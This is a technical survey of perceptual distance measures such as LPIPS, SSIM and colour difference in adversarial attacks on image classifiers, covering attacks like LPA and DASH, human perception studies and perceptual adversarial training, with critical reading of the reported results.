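2. Take a series of gradient steps on the whole expression. At each step, measure how quickly LPIPS distance grows in the gradient direction and choose the step's length accordingly. The LPIPS length of the steps falls from about $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/10$ during the series.
3. If the image is outside the ball at the end, multiply $\lambda$ by 10.
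4. Repeat the series of steps until there have been five, each continuing from the image that the last one reached.
5. If the final image is still outside, project it into the ball.

In the example, runs with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would leave the image outside the bound, and the run at 10 would bring it back inside.

LPA follows an ordinary gradient, so it does not need conjugate gradients. With 40 steps per series, AlexNet as the external network and projection by bisection, Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas give about 800 forward passes per image for PPGD and 610 for LPA, while ordinary PGD would need 40.

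LPA was usually the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, classifiers with ordinary adversarial training against L2 or L-infinity attacks had at most 0.3% accuracy against it. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both attacks and both projections on one ImageNet-100 classifier they had trained on perceptual adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy in percent, where lower means a stronger attack.

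| Attack | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD, self-bounded at 0.25 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| PPGD, bounded by AlexNet at 0.5 | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| LPA, self-bounded at 0.25 | 39.6 | 53.8 |
| LPA, bounded by AlexNet at 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The external bound makes a very large difference to LPA. This would be expected if the external attack exploits differences between AlexNet and the classifier, though the two bounds are only roughly equivalent. Newton's method strengthens both externally bounded attacks but weakens both self-bounded ones, and it is unclear why.

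### Why both attacks are approximate

The activation lists within $\epsilon$ of $\phi(x)$ form a Euclidean ball, but the images that produce them need not form a convex set. For example, a distance that is insensitive to one-pixel shifts would put a striped image close to its shifted copy, but their average could be flat grey, which looks like neither.

Because the allowed set has an irregular shape, PPGD's linear approximation is accurate only over short distances, and both projections can miss the nearest allowed image. For the same reason, LPA can stop at a local maximum of its objective, and no single $\lambda$ is guaranteed to lead to the best image in the ball.

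The approximations weaken the attacks but do not invalidate a successful one, because anyone can check the final image by computing its LPIPS distance, which is much easier than checking a Wasserstein distance. However, an LPIPS attack can fail even when the ball contains an adversarial example. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give a sense of how much LPA can miss. They lowered LPA's bound for each image until the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the median LPIPS distance LPA needed was about nine times that of their own attack.

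### Images that several attacks can fool

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared which ImageNet-100 test images were vulnerable to an L2 attack, to LPA, and to StAdv, a spatial attack that displaces pixels by small amounts. LPA fooled the classifier on nearly all the images vulnerable to either of the other attacks, and on some that were vulnerable to neither. The images vulnerable to the L2 attack and to StAdv overlapped only partly. The researchers suggest that these overlaps help explain why training against a perceptual attack protects against spatial attacks better than L2 training does.

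The comparison is weaker evidence for the NPTM than it looks because it counts the images on which attacks succeed, not the perturbations they use. If an L2 attack and LPA both succeed on a photograph of a dog, they may change it in completely different ways, and the L2 change may lie outside the LPIPS ball.

Because LPA is strong, it is also likely to fool the classifier on many of the same images as other attacks. If an attack fools a classifier on 98% of images, at most 2% can be vulnerable only to other attacks, whatever kinds of change each attack makes.

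As a more direct test, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance of CIFAR-10 images produced by the other attacks, L2, L-infinity, StAdv and ReColorAdv, which changes an image's colours. The average distance under AlexNet was 1.13, more than twice the bound of 0.5 they used for LPA. Many of these images must therefore be outside the ball that LPA searched. A larger ball would contain more of them but might allow more visible changes.

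### Distances as objectives instead of limits

Other attacks use a perceptual distance without fixing a limit on it. Some search for the smallest distance at which the classifier makes a mistake:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; D(\tilde{x},x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) \ne y$$

Rony and colleagues point out that finding the smallest adversarial distance for an image is equivalent to solving the bounded problem at every $\epsilon$. If the smallest distance is 0.3, the image is vulnerable at a bound of 0.5 and safe at 0.2. The distances for a test set therefore give a curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$. In practice, a search finds only an upper limit on the smallest distance, so the curve is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

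Attacks that minimize a fixed weighted sum of classification loss and distance set no limit on the change to any single image. The set of allowed changes is therefore undefined, and a success rate does not translate into robust accuracy. A defence might appear weak only because the attack made larger changes against it. Reporting the average distance does not solve this problem, because an average SSIM of 0.94 could come from images that all score 0.94 or from a set where half score 0.99 and half 0.89.

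A failure is also hard to interpret, because a weighted attack that returns an adversarial example at an LPIPS distance of 0.6 might have been able to find one at 0.5.

LPA also uses a penalty, but its final projection brings the perturbation back within the bound. Hameed and György reported success rates for their penalty-based SSIM attack at stated minimum SSIM values.

### Colour-difference attacks

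Colour was an early target for these attacks because pixel values poorly reflect how people see it. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced ReColorAdv, notes that distance in red, green and blue values correlates only weakly with the difference people perceive. The paper therefore also measures changes in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and in which Euclidean distance roughly matches perceived difference.

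*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) uses CIEDE2000, a more elaborate formula for the difference between two colours. According to Rony and colleagues, a colour difference is generally imperceptible when its CIEDE2000 value is below 1, and visible at a glance when the value is between 2 and 10.

Zhao and colleagues modified the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017. C&W minimizes the L2 distance plus a weighted term that rewards misclassification, and it searches for a suitable weight. The new version, PerC-C&W, replaces the L2 distance with the total colour difference over the image. With the largest search budget, both attacks always succeeded:

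| Attack | L2 | L-infinity | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| PerC-C&W | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |

PerC-C&W's perturbations had a 76% larger L-infinity distance but a 39% smaller colour difference. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that larger perturbations of this kind made classifiers more confident in the wrong label and transferred better to other classifiers.

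Rony and colleagues found errors in the CIEDE2000 implementation in the code for PerC-AL, a faster attack from the same project. The errors gave wrong values and gradients, so they may affect these reported colour differences as well as the search.

Even a correct colour-difference formula compares images one pixel at a time, so, like a pixel norm, it barely distinguishes uniform brightening from a checkerboard pattern. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) tries to account for both colour perception and spatial structure by limiting colour changes using distance in CIELAB, another perceptual colour space, and keeping smoothly textured regions intact.

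An attack tends to score best on the measure it optimizes. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compares PerC-AL with SSAH, an attack that concentrates changes in an image's fine detail. All three attacks in the table succeeded on 98% to 99% of ImageNet images.

| Attack | Total colour difference | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 152.51 | 0.67 |
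| PerC-AL | 90.62 | 1.59 |
| SSAH | 124.32 | 0.06 |

PerC-AL has the smallest colour difference but the largest change in low frequencies, the broad, smooth parts of the picture. Only tests with people could show which attack is hardest to see.

### Choosing the penalty weight automatically

Penalty methods are slow because the best weight can differ by orders of magnitude between images and classifiers, so C&W repeats the whole attack for several weights. Rony and colleagues' ALMA attack adjusts the weight at every step and works with L1, L2, CIEDE2000, LPIPS or SSIM.

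ALMA minimizes the distance plus a penalty that is large while the classifier is still correct. After each step, it sets the penalty's weight from the penalty's slope at the current image, so the weight rises while the attack is failing and falls once it succeeds. The weight can jump sharply, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST digit, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. If the attack has found no adversarial example and has stopped making progress, ALMA makes the penalty steeper. It returns the closest adversarial image it found.

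The table gives the typical total CIEDE2000 distance, summed over the image, that each attack needed. The thresholds for a single pair of colours do not apply to these totals.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL, 1,000 steps | 2.72 | 3.42 |
| C&W with CIEDE2000, up to 9,000 steps | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Coding errors must explain part of PerC-AL's weaker results. The comparison with C&W is fairer, and ALMA reached a smaller distance than C&W in far fewer steps. Differences this large also show why surviving one penalty-based attack should not count in a defence's favour, since the attack's penalty weights may have been poorly chosen.

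### DASH, 2025 to 2026

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines existing Lp attacks and uses SSIM to determine how much each contributes. The method, previously called DAASH, appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

In each stage of DASH, ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, each alter the current image, and an eleventh option leaves it unchanged. The stage's output is a weighted average of these eleven versions, which becomes the next stage's input. For example, if PGD raises a pixel by 7/255, another attack lowers it by 7/255, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the pixel rises by 3.5/255.

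DASH learns the weights by minimizing

$$1.3\,f_y(\tilde{x}) + \left(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde{x})\right)$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. LPIPS is not part of this loss. Nafi and colleagues report it as a separate score, and say that using it in place of SSIM gave similar results. The learned weights belong to a stage and not to an image, so the same mixture applies to the whole test set. Weights learned on one classifier also worked almost as well on others.

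The loss trades similarity for attack success at a fixed rate. A change that reduces the classifier's confidence by 0.1 improves the loss if it lowers SSIM by less than 0.13, however low SSIM already is.

On a robust CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH and a well-tuned C&W attack both succeeded on every image, with the same average SSIM of 0.944. When a further defence, such as JPEG compression, processed the images first, DASH's success rate averaged 99.8% over five settings, compared with 84.1% for C&W. Nafi and colleagues explain that C&W stops once the classifier is wrong, while their loss keeps lowering the correct class's confidence, so the error survives more processing.

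They also tested different numbers of stages on this classifier:

| Stages | Success without further defences | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 0.985 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.946 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.929 | 0.0209 |

Nafi and colleagues suggest that a second stage helps the attack escape poor local optima. But the second stage also quadrupled the images' LPIPS distance from the originals. The L-infinity attacks in the mixture have a limit of 7/255. If this limit applies to the image each stage receives, rather than to the original, two stages could change a pixel by up to 14/255. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a better search from that of a larger perturbation, as it could have with a fixed bound on the total perturbation.

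The bisection method of Laidlaw and colleagues brings an image inside an LPIPS bound, although no simple formula exists for the nearest allowed image. The same search would work for SSIM, which is 1 at the original and changes continuously along the line towards the altered image. Nafi and colleagues state that strictly clipping an image to an SSIM or LPIPS budget is impossible, but bisection would bring an image within either budget. Some of the images would stop fooling the classifier after this correction, and the share that still fooled it would be a success rate at a stated bound.

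## Do the distances agree with people about adversarial images?

The BAPPS judgments show how well distances agree with people on distortions that were not chosen to fool a network. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people about images from adversarial attacks and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility. This is the main evidence that an LPIPS ball resembles the set of changes people can't see. However, the correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it is much weaker evidence about single images.

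### The crowd study of 2020

Laidlaw and colleagues used the JND test, showing each image for one second with a 250-millisecond gap between images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, compared ImageNet-100 photographs with adversarial versions of them, shown in random order.

The images came from seven attacks at three bounds each. The attacks were L-infinity, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv, PPGD, LPA and a JPEG attack, which perturbs the frequency components that JPEG compression stores. PPGD and LPA used AlexNet to compute the LPIPS distance. Each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it.

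The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair and about 670 per combination of attack and bound. The paper also gives a figure of about 1,000 per combination, which would total 21,000. Some pairs showed the same image twice, and people called 4.1% of these different, so they should call about 4% of pairs different even if an attack is invisible.

The table gives the share of "different" answers. The L2 bounds are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

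| Attack | Bounds | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Perturbations within an L-infinity bound of 8/255, the usual bound for CIFAR-10, are often visible on these larger photographs even in a one-second look. Laidlaw and colleagues meant bounds with the same label to be about equally visible, but at the medium bounds, the share of perturbations people noticed ranges from 9% to 42%.

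They also describe LPA as imperceptible. Their main ImageNet-100 experiments use it with the medium bound of 0.5, at which people answered "different" for 27% of pairs. If people answer "different" 4.1% of the time when they don't notice a change, they noticed the change in about 24% of trials.

Laidlaw and colleagues averaged each distance over the image pairs from each attack and correlated the averages with how often people answered "different" for that attack. LPIPS with AlexNet had the highest correlation, 0.94, and a trained ResNet-50 came close. Even an untrained network did better than L2. The paper gives the other correlations, including SSIM's, only in a chart.

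The answers also let us compare attacks at similar visibility. At its medium bound, the L2 attack was visible in 12% of trials and succeeded on 59.0% of images. PPGD was visible in 9% and succeeded on 68.6%, while LPA at its small bound was visible in 14% and succeeded on 76.5%. Each attack was tested on a different classifier, one trained against that attack, so these success rates do not show how the attacks would rank on the same classifier.

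### What a correlation of averages leaves out

Averaging removes the differences between images in the same group. In the following invented example, three attacks each produce two images:

| | LPIPS, first image | Noticed by | LPIPS, second image | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Attack B | 0.6 | 60% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Attack C | 1.0 | 100% | 1.2 | 80% |

For the three attacks, the average LPIPS distances are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, and the average visibilities are 10%, 50% and 90%. These averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Over the six individual images the correlation is only 0.83, and within each attack LPIPS gives the larger distance to the image whose change is less visible. A bound applies to each image separately, so an attacker can exploit the errors that averaging hides.

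A correlation over single images would be noisy on the real data, because each pair has only five answers and the share of "different" answers can therefore only be a multiple of 20%.

Part of the 0.94 correlation comes from the study's design. Every attack's bound doubled from small to medium and again from medium to large, and visibility rose at each step for all seven attacks. Any distance that grows with the size of a perturbation, including L2, would also rise at each step.

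Putting different kinds of attack on one scale is harder, and Laidlaw and colleagues have separate evidence that favours LPIPS for this task. They measured images from the five attacks that do not use LPIPS. The Lp distances differed greatly between kinds of attack, while LPIPS gave similar distances to attacks of similar visibility.

The two LPIPS attacks fit this pattern less well. Both had a limit of 0.5, also measured with AlexNet, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD's images may have had smaller LPIPS distances than LPA's. If they did not, images at the same LPIPS distance differ a lot in visibility. In either case, the limit permits changes at least as visible as LPA's.

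Selection probably also inflates the 0.94 figure slightly, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet as the best of several networks on the same data. Like any JND test, the study measures only whether people notice a difference, so it can't be used to find the LPIPS distance at which an image's label stops being reliable.

### Holding one distance fixed

A more demanding way to test a distance is to search for images on which it fails. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced such a procedure in 2008, the maximum differentiation (MAD) competition, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as related to their own attacks. It compares two measures, A and B, as follows:

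1. Start from a distorted version of an image.
2. Keep A's value fixed, and search for the image with the highest value of B and the image with the lowest.
3. Show both results to people. If one looks much worse than the other, A is wrong to treat them as equal.
4. Exchange A and B and repeat.

Two distances can be tested against each other by searching for the images on which they disagree most and asking people to judge those images. Wang and colleagues did half of this in 2004, when they changed a picture of a boat to raise and lower its SSIM while holding its mean squared error fixed. The other half would hold SSIM fixed and vary the mean squared error. The method needs few human judgments because it searches directly for images that a random sample of distortions might never include.

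*E-LPIPS* (2019) proposes a version of LPIPS that combines results over many random transformations of the images. It includes a similar test in both directions. In one direction, the search held the LPIPS distance from a photograph fixed and moved the image as far as possible towards a different target. The L2 distance reached 16.2 times a small reference value on average with VGG as the LPIPS network, but only 3.0 times that value when E-LPIPS was held fixed instead.

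In the other direction, maximizing LPIPS while keeping the image within a small L2 distance of the original gave an LPIPS distance 3.12 times the average between different images in the dataset. Two nearly identical pictures were therefore further apart under LPIPS than two unrelated ones are on average.

These searches used L2 in place of human judgments. This is reasonable for very small distances, since an image with almost no pixel change must look the same. L2 is unreliable at larger distances, so people still need to confirm that the images in the first result look different. Ghildyal and Liu also deliberately fooled similarity metrics, starting from examples that people had already judged.

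LPA resembles one half of a MAD test because it maximizes the classifier's loss while keeping LPIPS below a limit. Its images therefore test LPIPS more severely than those of the L2 or colour attacks, which were not designed to keep LPIPS low.

### A test that includes the Wasserstein distance

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports a behavioural study that compared the Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, with human perception. The study also tested SSIM, distances between a deep network's representations, and all the pixel norms. None of the measures fitted people's answers. The L3 norm came closest, but hardly anyone uses it to limit attacks.

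Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the picture became just noticeably different from the original, and could go back to check. Sen and colleagues kept the 42 of 68 participants who responded correctly to four control trials in which an obvious change appeared at a known step.

This procedure has an advantage over testing a fixed bound because it finds each person's own threshold. If a distance matches human perception, every just-noticeable version of a photograph should be the same distance from the original, whatever kind of change produced it.

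There were ten kinds of change. Eight shifted a chosen set of pixel values towards mid-grey by the same amount $a$, and differed in how many values they changed and where. If $s$ values change, then for any $p$ above zero

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

Two changes with the same $s$ should therefore become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever the value of $p$. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at $a = 62$ and the change around the eyes at $a = 37$, probably because people look at the eyes. Both changes are just noticeable at these values, but every one of these norms makes the scattered change about 1.7 times as large as the other.

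The other two kinds of change came from FGSM and PGD. In the macaw photograph, people noticed PGD's pattern at a median L2 distance of 1,049, with values on a scale from 0 to 255, but noticed a uniform shift of every value towards grey only at 4,402. Spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values, these distances correspond to about 2/255 and 8.5/255 per value. These human thresholds confirm the problem raised by the uniform brightening and the checkerboard, that a fine texture is visible at a much smaller L2 distance than a smooth change.

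The good result for L3 seems to conflict with the crowd study, where even an untrained network beat L2. Differences in the perturbations may explain this. Sen and colleagues changed between one and all 268,203 values, in patterns that included solid rectangles and isolated dots, while Laidlaw and colleagues used only images from attacks. Three photographs and mostly artificial patterns are also a narrow basis for ranking distances. LPIPS is related to a network's representation of an image, but it normalizes and combines several layers and might do better.

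The study is evidence that the Wasserstein distance does not generally match perception, but neither it nor the crowd study included images from a Wasserstein attack. It is therefore unknown how easily people notice the heavy changes that Wu and colleagues' exact attacks make to a few pixels.

### Ratings of single images

Later studies have mostly shown people one image at a time, without the original. The largest, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), collected 34,600 ratings from 346 participants. It tested six "unrestricted" attacks, which have no pixel-norm limit. Three change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

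Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Because many of the attacks alter colour, participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness. They also had to show they could recognize an edited image, and the ratings included attention checks. In the first of the six experiments, 74 of the 128 people invited remained after these checks.

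Fazlija and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference between real and adversarial images does not show that they look alike, since the study may be too small. So they use an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points unless the data rule this out. None of the six attacks passed. People were not very sure about real photographs either, and rated them only 0.92 on average in the first experiment.

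Comparing a distance with people's ratings of individual images could in principle test it more strictly than comparing it with ratings averaged over each attack. However, if the 17,300 ratings of adversarial images cover all 7,000 images in the dataset, each image has only two or three ratings, and the noise in so few would lower any metric's correlation with them.

Agreement also depends on whether people compare an image with its original or judge whether it looks edited without seeing the original. If an attack repaints a white wall blue, the wall can look real to someone who never saw it white, although the L2 or LPIPS distance from the original is large. A small patch of unnatural colour on a face can look edited although the distance is small. Distances from the original are not designed to predict whether an image looks edited to someone who sees only that image, and in many real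 situations nobody has the original to compare.

Fazlija and colleagues also treat the two aims of a bound as independent conditions in their definition of an adversarial example. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and they must rate it about as real as unaltered images. The ratings in their study test only the second condition.

Two other studies used single images to measure how noticeable particular perturbations are. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether images were perturbed. The images had either no perturbation or one with an L-infinity bound of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. Participants first saw an example at 8/255 and knew what to look for, so this was probably a stricter test than a casual look.

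In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), people saw each adversarial face for two seconds and scored its visible flaws from 1 to 5. The paper's attack scored better than two earlier attacks. Such results help people choose between attacks or bounds, but they do not show which distance predicts the scores.

### LPIPS and DISTS as reported scores

Many papers report LPIPS, DISTS or SSIM instead of running a human study. Whether these scores are enough evidence depends on the claim. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) make a careful claim in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. An L1 bound limits the total change to an image, so an attack can still change a few values by a large amount. The paper adds a cap on the change to any single value and measures how the cap affects attack success and perceptual distance.

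The table gives their results for an ImageNet classifier. For each attack, they chose the tightest cap they tested that kept at least 95% of the original success rate, and they did so before looking at any perceptual score.

| Attack and cap | Success, uncapped and capped | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 89.4%, 85.5% | 0.0155, 0.0049 | 0.0194, 0.0074 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6%, 83.7% | 0.0098, 0.0073 | 0.0126, 0.0104 |
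| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 90.1%, 88.6% | 0.0041, 0.0025 | 0.0065, 0.0044 |

The capped attacks fooled the classifier on slightly fewer images. If the extra failures were on the images that needed the largest changes, the median distance would fall without any perturbation becoming smaller. Shirian and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only images on which both versions of the attack succeeded, and both distances were still lower with the cap.

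They conclude that the capped images have lower measured distortion, but say this does not show that people can't see the changes. The caution is justified, because nobody knows whether a fall in LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049 crosses a threshold of visibility. LPIPS also averages over positions, so a few bright specks in a large photograph add little to the score even if they are easy to see. In a separate comparison at equal L1 distance, the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 of the full brightness range. That makes a visible improvement plausible, but only a test with people could confirm it.

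*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, also avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible, even at the smallest L-infinity bound of 8/255. The average LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 at that bound to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from similar numbers. It compares two versions of an attack at the same strength, with LPIPS distances of about 0.24 and 0.38 and an SSIM of about 0.96 for both. On the basis of these scores, the paper calls the first version "reasonably imperceptible". In *RAID*, the average LPIPS at 16/255 is also 0.24, but SSIM is only 0.63. The two papers may have used different versions of LPIPS, in which case the values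 are not comparable. In the 2026 experiment, JPEG compression had lower LPIPS distances than the attack, although the paper notes that the compression introduced significant artifacts.

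## Perceptual adversarial training and its first results, 2020 to 2021

If an LPIPS ball roughly matches the changes people can't see, a classifier that stays accurate throughout the ball should also resist kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains a classifier on adversarial images limited by LPIPS distance. PAT made networks much more resistant to several attacks not used in training. But the same networks failed against LPA, the Lagrangian attack that searches the LPIPS ball itself, so accuracy throughout the ball can't fully explain their resistance to the other attacks.

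### A distance that changes during training

PAT has the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training, with an LPIPS ball as the allowed set:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\right]$$

In AlexNet-bounded PAT, a fixed AlexNet computes $d$. In self-bounded PAT, $d$ is computed from the activations of the classifier being trained, so every update of the weights $\theta$ also changes which images lie within $\epsilon$ of the original. For example, the same slightly blurred image might be at a distance of 0.4 from the original early in training and 0.6 later. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack could use the blur at first but not afterwards.

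In principle, a network could shrink the ball by making its activations more sensitive, instead of becoming robust within it. The weight update doesn't directly reward this, because it treats the attacked images as fixed.

A self-bounded network also computes its first distances from random weights. Laidlaw and colleagues defend using these distances because, in their crowd study, even an untrained network's LPIPS distance matched the visibility of perturbations better than L2 distance did.

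### Fast-LPA

LPA's five series of gradient steps make it too slow for training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with a shorter version, Fast-LPA, which uses a single series of $T$ steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the training image.
2. At step $t$, set the penalty weight to $\lambda = 10^{t/T}$ and follow the gradient of LPA's objective for an LPIPS length of about $\epsilon \times 0.1^{t/T}$.
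3. Return the last image, even if it is outside the ball.

With ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\lambda$ rises from 1.26 to 10 while the step length falls from 0.40 to 0.05. Ten steps in the same direction would cover a distance of about 1.7, so the image can move well outside the ball while the penalty is small and return as the penalty grows. Because $\lambda$ stops at 10, an image that would return only at $\lambda = 20$ stays outside.

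Leaving out the final projection would be a serious fault in an evaluation. If the stated bound is 0.5 and the attack succeeds with an image at 0.6, counting that success makes the classifier look weaker than it is at 0.5. In training, the image at 0.6 is only a harder example, and it is still useful as long as its label is right, but the stated training bound is no longer the real one.

Self-bounded Fast-LPA takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network for ten steps, compared with 10 of each for PGD. Laidlaw and colleagues saved time by attacking only the training images that the network already classified correctly. Self-bounded PAT still took about 12 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and five days on four processors for ImageNet-100.

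Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond*, sped up several kinds of adversarial training, including PAT. Every few epochs, their method attacks the whole training set and picks a small weighted subset whose combined gradient is close to that of the full set. It then trains only on the subset until the next selection. They report training two to three times faster, with slightly lower clean and robust accuracy.

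### The tests

Laidlaw and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 classifiers with PAT and others with several kinds of ordinary adversarial training. They attacked all of them with L-infinity and L2 perturbations from AutoAttack, the spatial attack StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. On ImageNet-100 they also used a JPEG attack. PAT used none of these attacks in training. Union accuracy here covers all of them but excludes the two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA.

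Some of the rival networks were trained on all the CIFAR-10 test attacks except PPGD and LPA. One version of this training used a randomly chosen attack for each batch, another minimized the average loss over the attacks, and a third minimized the largest loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with bounds of 8/255 for L-infinity, 1 for L2 and 0.5 for LPA.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
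|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All attacks, largest loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

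AlexNet-bounded PAT has the best union accuracy, 27.8%, but it is less accurate than L-infinity training on clean images (71.6% versus 86.8%) and under the L-infinity attack (28.7% versus 49.0%). PAT does better on the union because its accuracy is not very low under any of the four attacks, whereas the spatial attack reduces the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy to 4.8%. Almost every image that AlexNet-bounded PAT classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, it also classifies correctly under the other three.

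Self-bounded PAT is only half a point ahead of training on the largest loss. Its larger advantage is that it uses none of the four attacks during training and takes about a quarter of the time.

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium bounds from their crowd study, including 4/255 for L-infinity and 4.7 for L2:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
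|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| All attacks, random choice | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

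PAT looks better on ImageNet-100. The AlexNet-bounded network is at least as accurate as the L2-trained one on clean images and under L2 attacks, and has twice its union accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues say in their conference abstract that PAT more than doubles the union accuracy of the next best model. That is true on ImageNet-100, where self-bounded PAT has 32.5% and L2 training 12.3%, but not on CIFAR-10. The closest rival on CIFAR-10, training on the largest loss, needed too much computation to run on ImageNet-100, so nobody knows whether PAT would have kept its lead against it.

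A second summary figure in the paper, the mean accuracy against unseen attacks, overstates PAT's lead. On ImageNet-100, it is 46.4% for self-bounded PAT and 31.5% for L2 training. The L2 average comes to 31.5% only if it includes the network's 0.5% accuracy under LPA, while PAT's average excludes LPA. Over the four other attacks that L2 training never used, PAT averages 48.6% and L2 training 39.2%, which reduces the lead from 15 points to about 9.

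### How much depends on the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated CIFAR-10 training with different bounds, and once with a projection at the end of Fast-LPA.

| Distance network and training bound | Clean | L2 | Spatial | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, 0.4 | 84.1 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Self, 0.5, with projection | 83.9 | 38.5 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| Self, 0.5 | 82.4 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| AlexNet, 0.7 | 80.0 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
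| AlexNet, 1.0 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

Adding the projection had nearly the same effect on union accuracy as lowering the bound to 0.4, which supports the paper's explanation that omitting the projection makes the effective bound larger. The result also means that most of self-bounded PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on training with images outside the stated ball.

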